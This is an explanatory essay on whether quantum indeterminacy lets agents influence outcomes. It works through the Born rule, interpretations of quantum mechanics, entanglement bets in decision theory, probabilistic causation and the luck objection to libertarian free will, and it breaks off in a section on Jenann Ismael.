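# Quantum indeterminacy and whether it lets agents influence outcomes

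## What quantum physics leaves undetermined

Quantum mechanics is the physical theory of atoms, light and the particles that make up matter. Physicists developed it in the 1920s, and it remains one of their best-confirmed theories. Unlike earlier physics, it gives only a probability for each possible result of most experiments, not the result of a particular run. A physicist with the fullest description of a radium atom that the theory allows can calculate the chance that it decays in the next hour, but not whether it will. Physicists call this quantum indeterminacy.

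Since the late 1920s, some physicists and philosophers have thought that quantum indeterminacy leaves room for human choice. If the past and the laws of nature leave some events open, perhaps a brain, a mind or a chooser helps determine how they turn out. Others reply that an event nobody controls is no more useful to a chooser than one the past has already fixed. Judging between these views requires a little physics and a few terms from the free-will debate.

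### One measurement in numbers

The quantum state of a system is the mathematical description from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. The simplest case is a measurement with only two possible results, which we can label 0 and 1; the spin of an electron along some chosen direction is a real example. Write |0⟩ for the state in which the measurement is certain to give 0, and |1⟩ for the state in which it is certain to give 1. The theory then also allows states such as

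0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩

This is a superposition: a state that combines both possible results without being either one of them. The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are its amplitudes. To get from amplitudes to probabilities, physicists use the Born rule, after the physicist Max Born: the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. Here that gives 0.6² = 0.36 for result 0 and 0.8² = 0.64 for result 1, which add up to 1 as they should. (Amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers, which is why the rule refers to their size.)

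Each measurement gives either 0 or 1. If a laboratory prepares a thousand systems in this state and measures each one, about 360 will give 0, with a typical scatter of roughly 15 either way. The theory predicts both the 360 and the scatter, but it has no term that specifies which systems will give 0.

Repeating the measurement immediately on the same system gives the same result. The physicist Paul Dirac thought physical continuity required this, and concluded in 1935 that measurement makes the system jump into a state with a definite value. After a result of 0, the right state for further predictions is therefore |0⟩, and the 0.8 no longer appears in it. This change from a superposition to a state with one definite result is called collapse.

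Between measurements, the state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* explains, is deterministic and linear. Deterministic means that the state at one time, together with the equation, determines the state at any other time. Linear means that each part of a superposition evolves as it would alone. If |0⟩ would turn into A and |1⟩ into B, then the state above turns into 0.6 A + 0.8 B. So as long as no measurement intervenes, the present state fixes the odds for any later measurement, and on the standard reading only the individual result is left open.

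### Chance and ignorance

Perhaps the system was already a 0 or a 1, and the odds only measure our ignorance. Much of what people ordinarily call random is random only in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* cites a 2007 study by Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, which found that a flipped coin behaves the same way each time if its starting conditions are precisely controlled and nothing outside interferes. Chaos is a subtler case. On an ideal billiard table with a rounded obstacle, two balls that set off in almost the same direction soon follow very different paths, because each bounce off the obstacle magnifies the gap between them. Nobody could predict such a ball's path for long, but the path still follows from the ball's exact starting point and direction.

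The example above shows why the simplest version of the suspicion fails in the quantum case. A shuffled box of a thousand systems, 360 in state |0⟩ and 640 in state |1⟩, gives the same statistics as a thousand copies of the superposition if we measure whether each system is 0 or 1. A different measurement has two results, "plus" and "minus", whose states are the equal combinations (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Each system in the box has an even chance of giving plus, so about 500 do. For the superposition, we add the amplitudes before squaring. The sum (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 is about 0.99, and its square is 0.98, so about 980 of the thousand copies give plus. Physicists call this effect interference. In the laboratory, it also produces the bright and dark bands that electrons form after passing through two narrow slits.

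So a superposition is not a |0⟩ or a |1⟩ that we have failed to identify, but this doesn't rule out every kind of hidden cause. Randomness is fundamental, in the sense that matters here, if no further fact about the past would remove it, and a theory might add further facts to the quantum state without contradicting any of these numbers. It is also unclear whether data could settle the question. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from mathematical theorems that a deterministic model and a random one fit some processes equally well, however many observations we make, although other philosophers dispute the conclusions he drew from this.

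The plus-or-minus measurement also shows that how open the outcome is depends on which measurement is made. The same state leaves the result of a 0-or-1 measurement fairly uncertain and the result of a plus-or-minus measurement nearly certain.

### Readings with and without collapse

Physicists agree on the recipe for calculating probabilities. They disagree about what, if anything, to add to it, and collapse is one of the disputed additions. The trouble starts when one treats the measuring device as a quantum system too. Suppose its pointer moves to "0" when the system is in |0⟩ and to "1" when the system is in |1⟩. By linearity, the superposition must then lead to

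0.6 |0⟩|pointer at 0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩|pointer at 1⟩

This is an entangled state, a joint state of system and device in which their results are correlated, and it contains no single pointer reading. Yet anyone who looks at the device finds one. Physicists call this the measurement problem. The main responses, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* also surveys, are these:

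- Collapse on measurement: the superposition really gives way to one result, at random, with the Born rule's odds.
- Spontaneous collapse: the same happens by an amended law of nature, whether or not anyone measures.
- Knowledge-based readings: the quantum state expresses what someone knows or expects, and collapse is an update on learning the result.
- Hidden variables: the state is an incomplete description, and further facts pick out the result; in Bohmian mechanics, the best-developed version, these are the positions of particles.
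- Many-worlds: the Schrödinger equation always holds, and every result occurs, each on its own branch of reality.
- Relational quantum mechanics: a system has definite values only relative to other systems.

Quantum mechanics has therefore not clearly refuted determinism. Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics are deterministic, and so is superdeterminism, a hidden-variable view on which the experimenter's choice of measurement is correlated with the hidden facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism even ranks quantum mechanics among the best prospects for a genuinely deterministic theory in modern physics. It also notes that many now regard collapse as only apparent and attribute it to decoherence, the loss of observable interference as a system interacts with its surroundings. Still, most of those who have looked to physics for a gap that an agent might fill have had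 real, random collapse in mind, and their proposals make most sense on that assumption.

### Determinism and free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. People often confuse it with predictability, partly because of a famous passage in which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and so would be uncertain of nothing. But either can exist without the other. A chaotic system can be deterministic even if no one can predict its behavior. Parts of an undetermined world can also be highly predictable, as death rates are for an insurance company.

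The mere fact that determinism is false might also do very little to help someone making a choice. A world could be deterministic except that, once in a thousand years, a particle pops into existence somewhere within a thousand light-years. Determinism would be false there, but anyone who worried about it would have as much reason to worry as before. Indeterminism can help only if it occurs in or near the process of making decisions.

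The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two arguments that determinism threatens free will. The first is that if only one future is possible, nobody could have done otherwise than they did. The second is that if conditions in the distant past already sufficed for an action, the person who performs it is not its ultimate source. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist whether or not determinism is true, so a compatibilist must either find a fault in each argument or deny that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, in the first case, or being the ultimate source of one's actions, in the second. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political view) holds that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Other philosophers accept that free will and determinism conflict and doubt that anyone has free will.

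Libertarians disagree about what a free choice needs besides an open future. On event-causal views, the agent's reasons and other mental states cause the choice without determining it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, Elena has fairly strong reasons for one course and somewhat weaker reasons for another. Her reasons cause her to decide on the first, but until she decides, there is a chance that she will not. Agent-causal views add that the agent as a whole, a persisting thing rather than an event, causes the decision, and that nothing causes the agent to do so. A smaller group holds that free actions need no cause.

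All of these views have to answer a worry about luck. If everything about Elena and the world up to the moment of decision is compatible with either choice, it is hard to see what about her explains the choice she makes. Quantum mechanics sharpens this worry because, on the collapse reading, the complete prior state of a system explains only the probabilities of some events.

### How the question arose

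The astronomer Arthur Eddington brought the question to a wide public in *The nature of the physical world* (1928), based on lectures he gave in Edinburgh in early 1927. He had revised them to take account of Werner Heisenberg's new uncertainty principle, which says that no particle has both an exact position and an exact velocity. Eddington asked readers to imagine 500 atoms in the same excited state, each able to drop to either of two lower states. The theory predicts that about 400 will drop to one state and 100 to the other, but nothing about an individual atom shows which group it belongs to. Eddington concluded that physics "withdraws its moral opposition to freewill", and that anyone who still believed the mind was determined would have to argue for it from the study of the mind.

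Eddington also argued that if physical law leaves a brain several possible behaviours, "the decision between the possible behaviours is what we call volition". He rejected the idea that a decision acts on the brain through one or a few key atoms that work as a switch. Heat and constant collisions would drown out any single atom's effect, and he could not believe that one wrong jump in Einstein's brain would have left a flaw in the theory of relativity. In large groups of atoms, individual variations average out, much as a life-insurance company stays solvent though no one can say when a given customer will die. He therefore felt driven to suppose that the mind can "tamper with the odds", making atoms in a conscious brain behave together in ways that atoms elsewhere do not. He said openly that he would have preferred to avoid this conclusion.

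By 1939 Eddington had found a dilemma in his own proposal. In a passage from *The Philosophy of Physical Science* that Information Philosopher reproduces, he wrote that if behaviour within Heisenberg's limits is wholly a matter of chance, volition does not determine it. If it is not wholly a matter of chance, the limits are irrelevant, because physicists calculate them on the assumption that the behaviour is uncorrelated. The second half seems more damaging to anyone who hopes to base free will on current physics, because the theory that was supposed to make room for a mind's influence would no longer apply if a mind organised quantum events.

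In his 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics, the mathematician John von Neumann distinguished "Process 1", the collapse that goes with a measurement, from "Process 2", the smooth evolution under the Schrödinger equation. According to *An introduction to quantum measurements with a historical motivation* (2019), he relied on Process 2 as far as he could because Process 1 violates causality. Process 2 covers the system's interaction with one atom of the apparatus and that atom's interactions with others. Somewhere, though, the physicist has to place a cut between what is observed and what does the observing, and apply Process 1 there. Von Neumann held that the location of this cut is to some extent arbitrary. It can fall between the system and the apparatus, at the observer's retina, or further back in the nervous system.

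Later writers often credited von Neumann with the view that consciousness causes collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the opposite of his position, because he allowed the cut between the observed system and the observer to fall before the measuring apparatus, which requires no conscious observer. *Between Myth and History* (2025) also finds no passage where he literally says that perception causes collapse. It was the physicist Eugene Wigner who proposed in 1961 that a conscious observer causes a real, physical collapse.

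### Where an agent might come in

Eddington and Wigner proposed quite different roles for the mind, and others are possible. In Wigner's proposal, a system in the state 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ collapses to a definite result only when someone becomes aware of it. That alone would not let the observer influence which result occurs, and the probabilities would stay at 0.36 for |0⟩ and 0.64 for |1⟩.

An experimenter also chooses what to measure. Measuring whether a qubit is "plus or minus" instead of "0 or 1" changes the possible results and their probabilities. Experimenters do this every day, but it is disputed whether a mind could do something similar inside its own brain.

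Eddington's early proposal that the mind shifts the odds is bolder and departs from the Born rule. If an agent could raise the probability of getting 0 from 0.36 to 0.40, a thousand runs would give about 400 zeros instead of the 360 that quantum theory predicts. The count typically varies by about 15, so a modest experiment could begin to show the difference.

Alternatively, an agent might determine whether a given run produces 0 or 1 without changing the probabilities. A thousand runs would still give about 360 zeros.

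## Predicting an outcome and affecting it

People can predict uncertain events, and they can act to make them more or less likely. Determining an outcome without changing its probability would be a different and unusual power. Discussions of mind and quantum chance often shift between these three abilities.

To predict an outcome O is to assign it a probability from information about it:

P(O | information)

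The closer this number is to 0 or 1, the more confident the prediction. To affect O is to act so that its probability differs from what it would have been under another act. If A and B are two things a person could do, she can affect O when

P(O | do A) ≠ P(O | do B)

In P(B | do A), the word "do" means that someone brings A about rather than just observing it. A low barometer reading is good evidence of rain, so P(rain | the needle is low) is high. But pushing the needle down does not affect the weather, so P(rain | do push the needle down) is the same as the chance of rain without the push.

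Settling an outcome means making it occur instead of another on a particular occasion. Comparing probabilities cannot show whether someone has done this, because two occasions could have exactly the same odds and differ only in whether anyone settled the result.

### A photon at a filter

A photon, or particle of light, can have a polarisation: a direction, at right angles to its path, in which its electric field oscillates. Suppose a source emits vertically polarised photons, and an experimenter places a polarising filter in their way with its axis at an angle θ to the vertical. Each photon either passes or ends in the filter. Relative to the filter, its state is the superposition

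cos θ |pass⟩ + sin θ |absorbed⟩

and the Born rule gives

P(pass | do set the filter to θ) = cos²θ

At 0° the photon is certain to pass. The chance falls to 0.75 at 30°, 0.5 at 45°, 0.25 at 60° and 0 at 90°. (The earlier state with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 53°.)

An experimenter who turns the filter from 0° to 60° therefore affects the outcome by lowering the photon's chance of passing from 1 to 0.25. But at 60° she can't say whether the next photon will pass. The theory gives her only the probability of 0.25, and her setting of the filter doesn't select either result. *Free Will and Randomness* (Calude and Poznanović, 2014) reports a theorem that, given certain assumptions, an observer can only guess the results of some quantum measurements. The theorem applies only to systems with at least three distinguishable states, so it doesn't settle whether some further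 fact could improve her prediction about the polarisation of a single photon.

If the experimenter turns the filter to 90°, however, she makes sure the photon does not pass. She therefore affects the outcome, can predict it with certainty, and settles it. People settle most things this way, by moving the probability of an outcome to 0 or 1.

Predicting and affecting can come apart in either direction, as four cases show:

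| | She can affect the outcome | She cannot affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **She can predict it confidently** | She turns her filter from 0° to 90°, and knows that the photon will not pass. | She reads in an almanac that there will be an eclipse next year. |
| **She cannot predict it confidently** | She turns her filter from 0° to 45°, and the photon now has an even chance of passing. | A stranger in another laboratory has fixed a filter at 45°, and a photon is on its way to it. |

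Turning the filter from 0° to 45° makes the result harder to predict. So how well someone can predict the result is not a good measure of how much she influences it.

### Choosing a lottery

A woman uses a Geiger counter to decide what to have for lunch. She puts it near a weak radioactive source that makes it click once every ten seconds on average. If it clicks within the next seven seconds, she will eat soup, and otherwise salad. The chance of at least one click in t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/10), so soup has about an even chance. If she waits for twenty seconds instead, the chance of soup rises to about 0.86. She affects what she eats by choosing the rule and the waiting time, which set the odds, but she does not choose whether the counter clicks.

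Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016) argue in *Free will is compatible with randomness* that a person can intentionally flip a coin but cannot intentionally get heads. On their definition, an agent chooses freely if she has at least two options and full control over which she takes. They then consider an agent who consults a random device. If she ignores its output, or treats it as advice and makes up her own mind, she keeps full control. She might also let one output determine whether a second will decide for her, or do whatever the device indicates. In the last case she gives up the decision, but no more so, they argue, than if she had asked a friend to choose.

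This seems right about lunch, where the woman set up the arrangement and can still refuse the soup. It is less reassuring if the chance event is the decision itself, somewhere in her brain, because then there is nobody separate from the random process who can choose to use it or overrule its result.

In an interview quoted by Calude and colleagues, the physicist Anton Zeilinger describes quantum measurement in similar terms, as involving the experimenter's freedom to choose the measuring equipment and nature's freedom in the answer it gives. Nature's "freedom" can only mean that nothing fixes the answer in advance. The experimenter's freedom to choose the equipment is enough to affect the outcome, and Zeilinger's description does not give her nature's freedom as well.

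### Knowing a distant result

Entanglement gives the sharpest case of prediction without influence. Suppose a source sends one photon to Alice and another to Bob, in the joint state

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

where |0⟩ now stands for vertical polarisation and |1⟩ for horizontal. Alice sets her filter at an angle α and Bob sets his at β. This particular state has the same form whichever pair of perpendicular directions we use to write it, so Alice's photon has an even chance of passing at any α.

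If it passes, the state to use for Bob's photon is polarisation along α, and his photon passes with probability cos²(β − α). If Alice's filter absorbs her photon, the state to use for Bob's is polarisation at right angles to α, and his photon passes with probability sin²(β − α). Each case has a probability of one half, so Bob's overall chance is

P(Bob's photon passes) = ½ cos²(β − α) + ½ sin²(β − α) = ½

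because cos² and sin² of the same angle add up to 1. Alice's angle has dropped out. Bob's odds are one half whether she sets her filter at 0°, at 60° or at any other angle, and they are the same if she leaves her photon alone. The general result, which covers every entangled state and every measurement, is no-signalling: nothing done to one half of an entangled pair changes the odds of results on the other half.

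Yet Alice's result can tell her Bob's. If both filters are vertical and her photon passes, she knows that his will pass too:

P(Bob's passes | Alice's passed) = 1

P(Bob's passes | do α = 0°) = P(Bob's passes | do α = 60°) = ½

The probability of 1 depends on learning her result, which she cannot choose. If a mind could bias its own measurements, the two halves in the sum would no longer be equal, and it could send signals.

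Alice can, however, affect whether the two results agree. With Bob's filter vertical, turning hers from 0° to 60° lowers the chance of agreement from 1 to 0.25. They can detect this change only by comparing their records, because each still gets an even mixture of passes and absorptions.

In Bohmian mechanics, a hidden-variable theory, the choice of measurement on one particle influences the other, as Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper point out in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* But nobody can know the particles' exact positions, and after averaging over their possible positions, the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the other particle's results. Whether Alice affects Bob's result therefore depends on which probability is meant. Her choice might change the probability given a complete description of the hidden facts, but not given anything that she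 or Bob could know.

### Bets on entangled particles

Two theories of rational choice also differ over whether to evaluate an option by evidence or by influence. As Kment summarizes them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, evidential decision theory judges an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, and causal decision theory judges it by what the agent believes about its causal connections to them. Roughly, an evidential theorist weights each outcome O by P(O | A), treating her own act A as a piece of information, while a causal theorist uses P(O | do A).

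For most choices this makes no difference. The exceptions go by the name of Newcomb problems, and Koberinski and colleagues offer a small one. You can see a fifty-dollar bill in an open box. A closed box holds either a thousand dollars or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Two days ago you took a personality test, and the tester put the thousand dollars in the closed box if your answers suggested that you would take only that one. Suppose the tester is right 60% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then the expected payoffs, with your choice treated as evidence, are

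- closed box only: 0.6 × $1,000 = $600
- both boxes: 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $1,050 = $450

An evidential theorist takes only the closed box. A causal theorist takes both boxes, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and the two together always contain fifty dollars more than the closed box alone.

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, argue that entangled particles create a conflict of this kind, and that causal decision theory fares worse in it. (EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who drew attention to such correlations in 1935.) Each of their two devices has three settings and displays "yes" or "no". The devices always agree when their settings are the same, and agree a quarter of the time when their settings are different. Each device alone gives "yes" half the time. Alice's and Bob's filters behave exactly this way if the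 three settings are 0°, 60° and 120°.

In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Schwarz works through a version from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. You pick two different settings for the devices and then bet on whether the readings will be the same or different. A winning bet on "same" pays $2 and a winning bet on "different" pays $1. The quantum probabilities are 0.25 for "same" and 0.75 for "different", so the bets have expected payoffs of $0.50 and $0.75, and you should bet on "different".

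Ahmed assumes that neither reading causes the other, and infers that a causal theorist must treat them as statistically independent once the settings are given. But two independent readings can be sure to match only if each is already certain. Perfect agreement at equal settings therefore requires a fixed answer for each of the three settings, the same on both devices. Since there are only two possible answers, at least two settings must share one. So for at least one pair of different settings, the probability of agreement must be at least one third. "Same" on that pair then seems to be worth at least $0.67, and "different" at most $0.67. A causal theorist who reasons like this will rate some bet on "same" at least as highly as any bet on "different", although it is the worse bet according to both quantum mechanics and experiment.

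Ahmed and Caulton find such conflicts under three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, all of which treat some part of the correlation as non-causal. They argue that giving even a small probability to any of the three is a strong reason to reject causal decision theory. They concede that the conflicts do not arise under any version of many-worlds. Eric Cavalcanti had made a similar argument in 2010, but he allowed that one could instead conclude that causal decision theory draws a practical distinction between theories once thought empirically equivalent.

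The replies dispute the step from "neither causes the other" to "statistically independent". Koberinski and colleagues argue that causal decision theory needs only the dependencies that exist in nature, whether or not we call them causal. A causal theorist should therefore use the chances that experiment supports, and in these experiments the readings are not independent. They add that two of the three hypotheses are denials of the independence that Ahmed and Caulton then impose. Choosing to bet on "same" also neither causes agreement nor provides evidence for it, so the case is unlike the one with the two boxes.

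Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this. They suggested that the causally relevant chances might vary from run to run and so need not match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that such variation does not help. If the chance of agreement, averaged across the three pairs, were at least one third in every run, the frequency over many runs could not be one quarter, provided the settings did not depend on whatever varied. Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence in the way Ahmed needs. Suppose the devices were at the same setting and the run is over, but you have not seen the readings. Buying a bet on "same" now has no influence on the readings, but it would be odd to conclude that the chance of agreement is only one half.

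These replies seem to succeed against the two hypotheses on which one device's reading depends non-causally on the other's reading or setting. The remaining hypothesis, which resembles superdeterminism, is harder to dismiss. On this hypothesis, the settings are correlated with the particles' earlier state, though neither causes the other. Koberinski and colleagues object that Ahmed and Caulton's model for this case conflicts with a known theorem about hidden variables. But anyone who took the hypothesis seriously would face a real Newcomb problem, because if it were true, choosing a setting would be evidence about a past state that the choice does not affect, just as taking one box is.

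### Causes that do not determine their effects

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the old assumption that a cause must make its effect inevitable in her inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Causality and determination* (1971). That assumption implies that if nothing fixes whether a photon passes through a filter, the experimenter who turned the filter cannot have caused it to pass.

*What does causality have to do with necessity?* (Steward, 2022) reconstructs one of Anscombe's arguments, which concerns infection. If I have had a single contact with someone who has a contagious disease, and then I catch it, I can know that the contact caused my illness without knowing whether it made the illness inevitable. A doctor may be unable to say whether it did. Anscombe proposed that effects "derive from, arise out of, come of" their causes. On her view, some causes also necessitate their effects,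 but that is not what makes them causes.

A defender of necessity can reply that the contact was only part of the cause, and that the whole cause, including how long the contact lasted, how close it was, my age and my vaccinations, might have guaranteed the illness. Anscombe answered that this assumption needs support, and that we understand the causal claim without settling whether the assumption is true. Steward observes that this answer is not conclusive, since people might recognise causes without fully grasping what causation involves. Steward also notes that "derives from" is nearly a synonym for "is caused by", although Anscombe may have meant that causation is too basic to analyse.

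Anscombe's stronger case came from the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter near radioactive material, so that the bomb will go off if the counter reaches a certain reading. Suppose nothing determines whether the counter will reach it. If the bomb explodes, the arrangement still caused the explosion. Someone who holds that causes necessitate their effects can no longer reply that the description left out some conditions, unless the decay has hidden causes.

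Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, gives a more exact account. An event c is a cause of a later event e if both occur and e's chance just after c was much higher than it would have been without c. By "much higher" Lewis means higher by a large factor, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. His example is also a bomb wired to a randomising device. A low setting makes it less likely that you will cause an explosion, but if the bomb does go off, you caused it. If a low enough chance ruled out causation, a mischief-maker could set the device below some threshold and be sure of causing no explosion, which is absurd.

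According to Lewis, we can say that a chance event had a cause, but not that something caused it to happen rather than not. This fits the distinction between affecting an outcome and settling it. Whoever wired the bomb affected the outcome and caused the explosion, but did not settle whether the bomb would explode.

An action can raise an outcome's probability without causing it, or cause it without raising its probability, as Glynn (2011) notes in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*. Lewis describes a case of the second kind. A reliable system is about to produce some effect. I throw a switch that turns it off and starts an unreliable system, which happens to work. I have made the effect less likely, but I have still caused it, because each step in the chain that led to it depended on the step before.

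*Overlappings* (Schaffer, 2000) gives a fairy-tale example of raising an outcome's chance without causing it. Merlin casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana casts an independent spell with a 0.5 chance of doing the same to the prince and the queen. With both spells, the prince's chance of becoming a frog is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whereas without Morgana's it would be 0.5. The king and the prince turn into frogs, but the queen does not. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog, but it evidently failed, and Merlin's spell transformed him.

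The same example works with radioactive atoms instead of wizards. Schaffer puts one uranium-238 atom and one radium-226 atom in an otherwise empty box. Either may decay by emitting an alpha particle, which turns uranium into thorium and radium into radon. Later the box contains a thorium atom, an alpha particle and the intact radium atom. The radium made an alpha particle more likely, but this one came from the uranium. Philosophers had dealt with some earlier counterexamples by checking each link in the chain between cause and effect. For instance, a second gunman who stands ready but never fires raises the chance of the victim's death, but no complete chain of events connects him to it. This solution doesn't work for Schaffer's atoms, because there are no intermediate links between an atom and its emission to check.

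Whether an act affects an outcome, as defined here, therefore depends on the odds the act creates, while whether it causes the outcome depends partly on what happens afterwards. Morgana affected the prince's prospects without causing his misfortune.

### Would it have happened anyway?

People often explain their part in an event by saying that it would not have happened without them. This can be true of Feynman's bomb, which would have had no chance of exploding if no one had wired it. The claim is doubtful when the event might also have happened by chance without them.

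Suppose the experimenter turns the filter from 60° to 30°, which raises a photon's chance of passing from 0.25 to 0.75, and the next photon passes. Would it have passed if she had left the filter alone? Lewis discusses a similar case, in which an act gives an event an 88% chance instead of 3%. He holds that we can say only that the event would have been much less likely without the act. He rejects an objector's view that a hidden feature of the world settles what would have happened, even if nobody can discover it. On that view, the event would probably not have happened without the act, so the act was only probably its cause.

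Of a thousand photons, about 750 pass at 30° and about 250 would have passed at 60°. By choosing 30°, the experimenter therefore gets about 500 extra passes, but if Lewis is right, there is no fact about which 500 they are. In Bohmian mechanics there would be such a fact, because each particle's starting position determines what it would do at either angle.

Matters look different when the act lies outside the chancy process. Most people would say that if the woman at lunch had reversed her rule, the counter would still have clicked and she would have eaten salad. With a seven-second wait, soup has about an even chance under either rule, so reversing the rule barely affects her lunch in the sense defined above, even though it would have changed what she ate today. She can't exploit this because she doesn't know beforehand whether the counter will click.

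### What a decision needs

None of these puzzles has to be solved before someone can choose sensibly. Suppose a farmer's crop, worth $10,000 if it survives, has a 0.2 chance of surviving a frost. Covers costing $3,000 would raise the chance to 0.7. The expected values are

- with covers: 0.7 × $10,000 − $3,000 = $4,000
- without covers: 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000

The farmer should buy the covers, and would still gain on average at any price below $5,000. The crop may die under the covers, or might have survived without them, but the farmer needs only the two probabilities and the values to decide, and doesn't have to know or determine what will happen.

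Being able to guarantee the result would still be valuable. If the farmer could ensure the crop's survival at no cost, the expected value would be the full $10,000. Influencing the odds is enough to make a choice matter, but it leaves some of what people care about to chance.

If an act does not change the odds of an outcome, the outcome gives no reason to perform it. If Alice wins $100 whenever Bob's photon passes, her expected prize is $50 whatever the angle of her filter, so she should not pay to turn it. But if she wins whenever their results agree, and Bob's filter is vertical, turning hers from 60° to 0° raises her expected prize from $25 to $100.

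The farmer's calculation also does not depend on where the uncertainty comes from. If the weather is deterministic, the exact state of the air already fixes whether the crop would survive with covers and whether it would survive without them. The figures 0.2 and 0.7 would then measure the farmer's ignorance, but the covers would be just as good a purchase.

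## The view that agents need no help from chance

A frost forecast worries a farmer, the worry leads her to decide to cover her crop, and the covers affect the harvest. Many philosophers and physicists think that all human influence works through ordinary causes like these. They hold that beliefs, wishes and deliberation are physical processes with physical effects, and that quantum randomness adds nothing to anyone's control. To defend this view, they need to show that ordinary causes can supply control and that chance could not.

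### Determined or random

The argument against chance has the form of a dilemma:

1. The past and the laws of nature either fix what a person does or leave it open.
2. If they fix it, the act was certain before she made up her mind, and chance has no part in it.
3. If they leave it open, nothing fixes which of the possible acts occurs. Her character, wishes and reasoning belong to the past that left it open.
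4. Nobody controls what nothing fixes.
5. So chance cannot give anyone control over what they do.

Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, illustrate this with a writer typing a sentence. In a deterministic world, the writer could not have typed anything else. In an indeterministic one, that sentence might have had a 40% chance and another a 60% chance. The future would be open, but the writer would have no more control over which sentence appeared. Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, likewise holds that fixed probabilities constrain an agent no less than fixed outcomes do.

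The argument goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act as one's will determines. Everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this liberty. Liberty as freedom from necessity would be "the same thing with chance", and Hume thought everyone agreed that chance did not exist. He added that we blame people for acts that come from something lasting in their character. Quantum mechanics gives a reason to think chance does exist, but the point about blame doesn't depend on whether it does. If a random event in my brain made me insult a friend, she would learn little about me from the insult.

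According to Information Philosopher's *Free Will as Involving Indeterminacy and Inconceivable Without It*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart presented determinism and indeterminism as contradictories, with no third possibility. He defined determinism as "unbroken causal continuity" and indeterminism as the view that "pure chance" reigns to some extent. These definitions exclude a third possibility only if every undetermined event is pure chance. Anscombe's example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter is a counterexample, because someone causes the explosion without making it inevitable.

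Libertarians therefore reject step 4. Event-causal libertarians hold that a person controls an undetermined choice because her reasons cause it, while agent-causal libertarians hold that she controls it because she causes it herself. Widerker and Schnall, in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, report the standard libertarian complaint that the objection begs the question by assuming that an undetermined decision must be random. Compatibilists can accept step 4, but they have to explain how someone can control an act that was certain beforehand. Anyone who thinks that neither side succeeds must conclude that nobody has free will, whether or not determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen found both difficulties compelling but still believed in free will, so he accepted that it is a mystery, as *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* recounts.

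The complaint about begging the question seems fair, because step 4 is close to what the argument is supposed to prove. But rejecting step 4 shows only that control might survive chance. The philosopher Mark Balaguer points out that libertarians also need the indeterminacy itself to help make the decision the person's own. Otherwise, someone would count as free in their sense even if her desires made her decisions all but certain and chance almost never mattered. Balaguer calls such a person "virtually-Hume-free".

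### The person as part of physics

One worry about determinism is that if physics fixed my act long ago, I contributed nothing to it. In *Thou Art Physics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) traces this worry to people picturing "me" and "physics" as separate causes of the future without noticing it. In that picture, if physics already determines the future, there is nothing left for me to do.

Yudkowsky argues that a person is part of physics and so does not compete with it. A person's weighing of options is one of the physical processes through which the past leads to the future. Nobody asks whether a hand picks up a cup or whether only the fingers, thumb and palm do, because we can see that they make up the hand. We can't see atoms making up a thought in the same way, and he thinks this is why people can treat a brain scan as evidence that the brain makes a person's choices instead of the person.

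He goes further with a position he calls "requiredism", which holds that choice, control and responsibility require determinism, at least in places. He argues that people could not determine the future if physics did not. To carry out a plan, a person needs lawful connections between the plan, her movements and their results, and in utter chaos there would be none.

The corrected picture is a good answer to the idea that physics leaves people with nothing to do. The argument for requiredism is weaker, because it compares lawful order with utter chaos and ignores the many cases in between. Control needs regularity, but stable probabilities can provide it. The farmer's covers only raise the crop's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.7, yet they give the farmer some control over the harvest. In *A Chance for Attributable Agency* (2015), the physicist Hans Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller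 point out that the building blocks of proteins move randomly through a cell, and the channels in its membrane behave randomly too, but cells still make proteins and transmit signals efficiently.

### Ismael on self-government

The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael has worked out in more detail how a physical system could control what it does. She too expects no help from quantum chance. In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, she writes that we want our actions to originate in our wills, not in "random, spontaneous acts of nature". She writes in a draft preface, *Physics and Free Will*, that replacing Newton's mechanics with quantum mechanics "adds some messiness without helping the problem".

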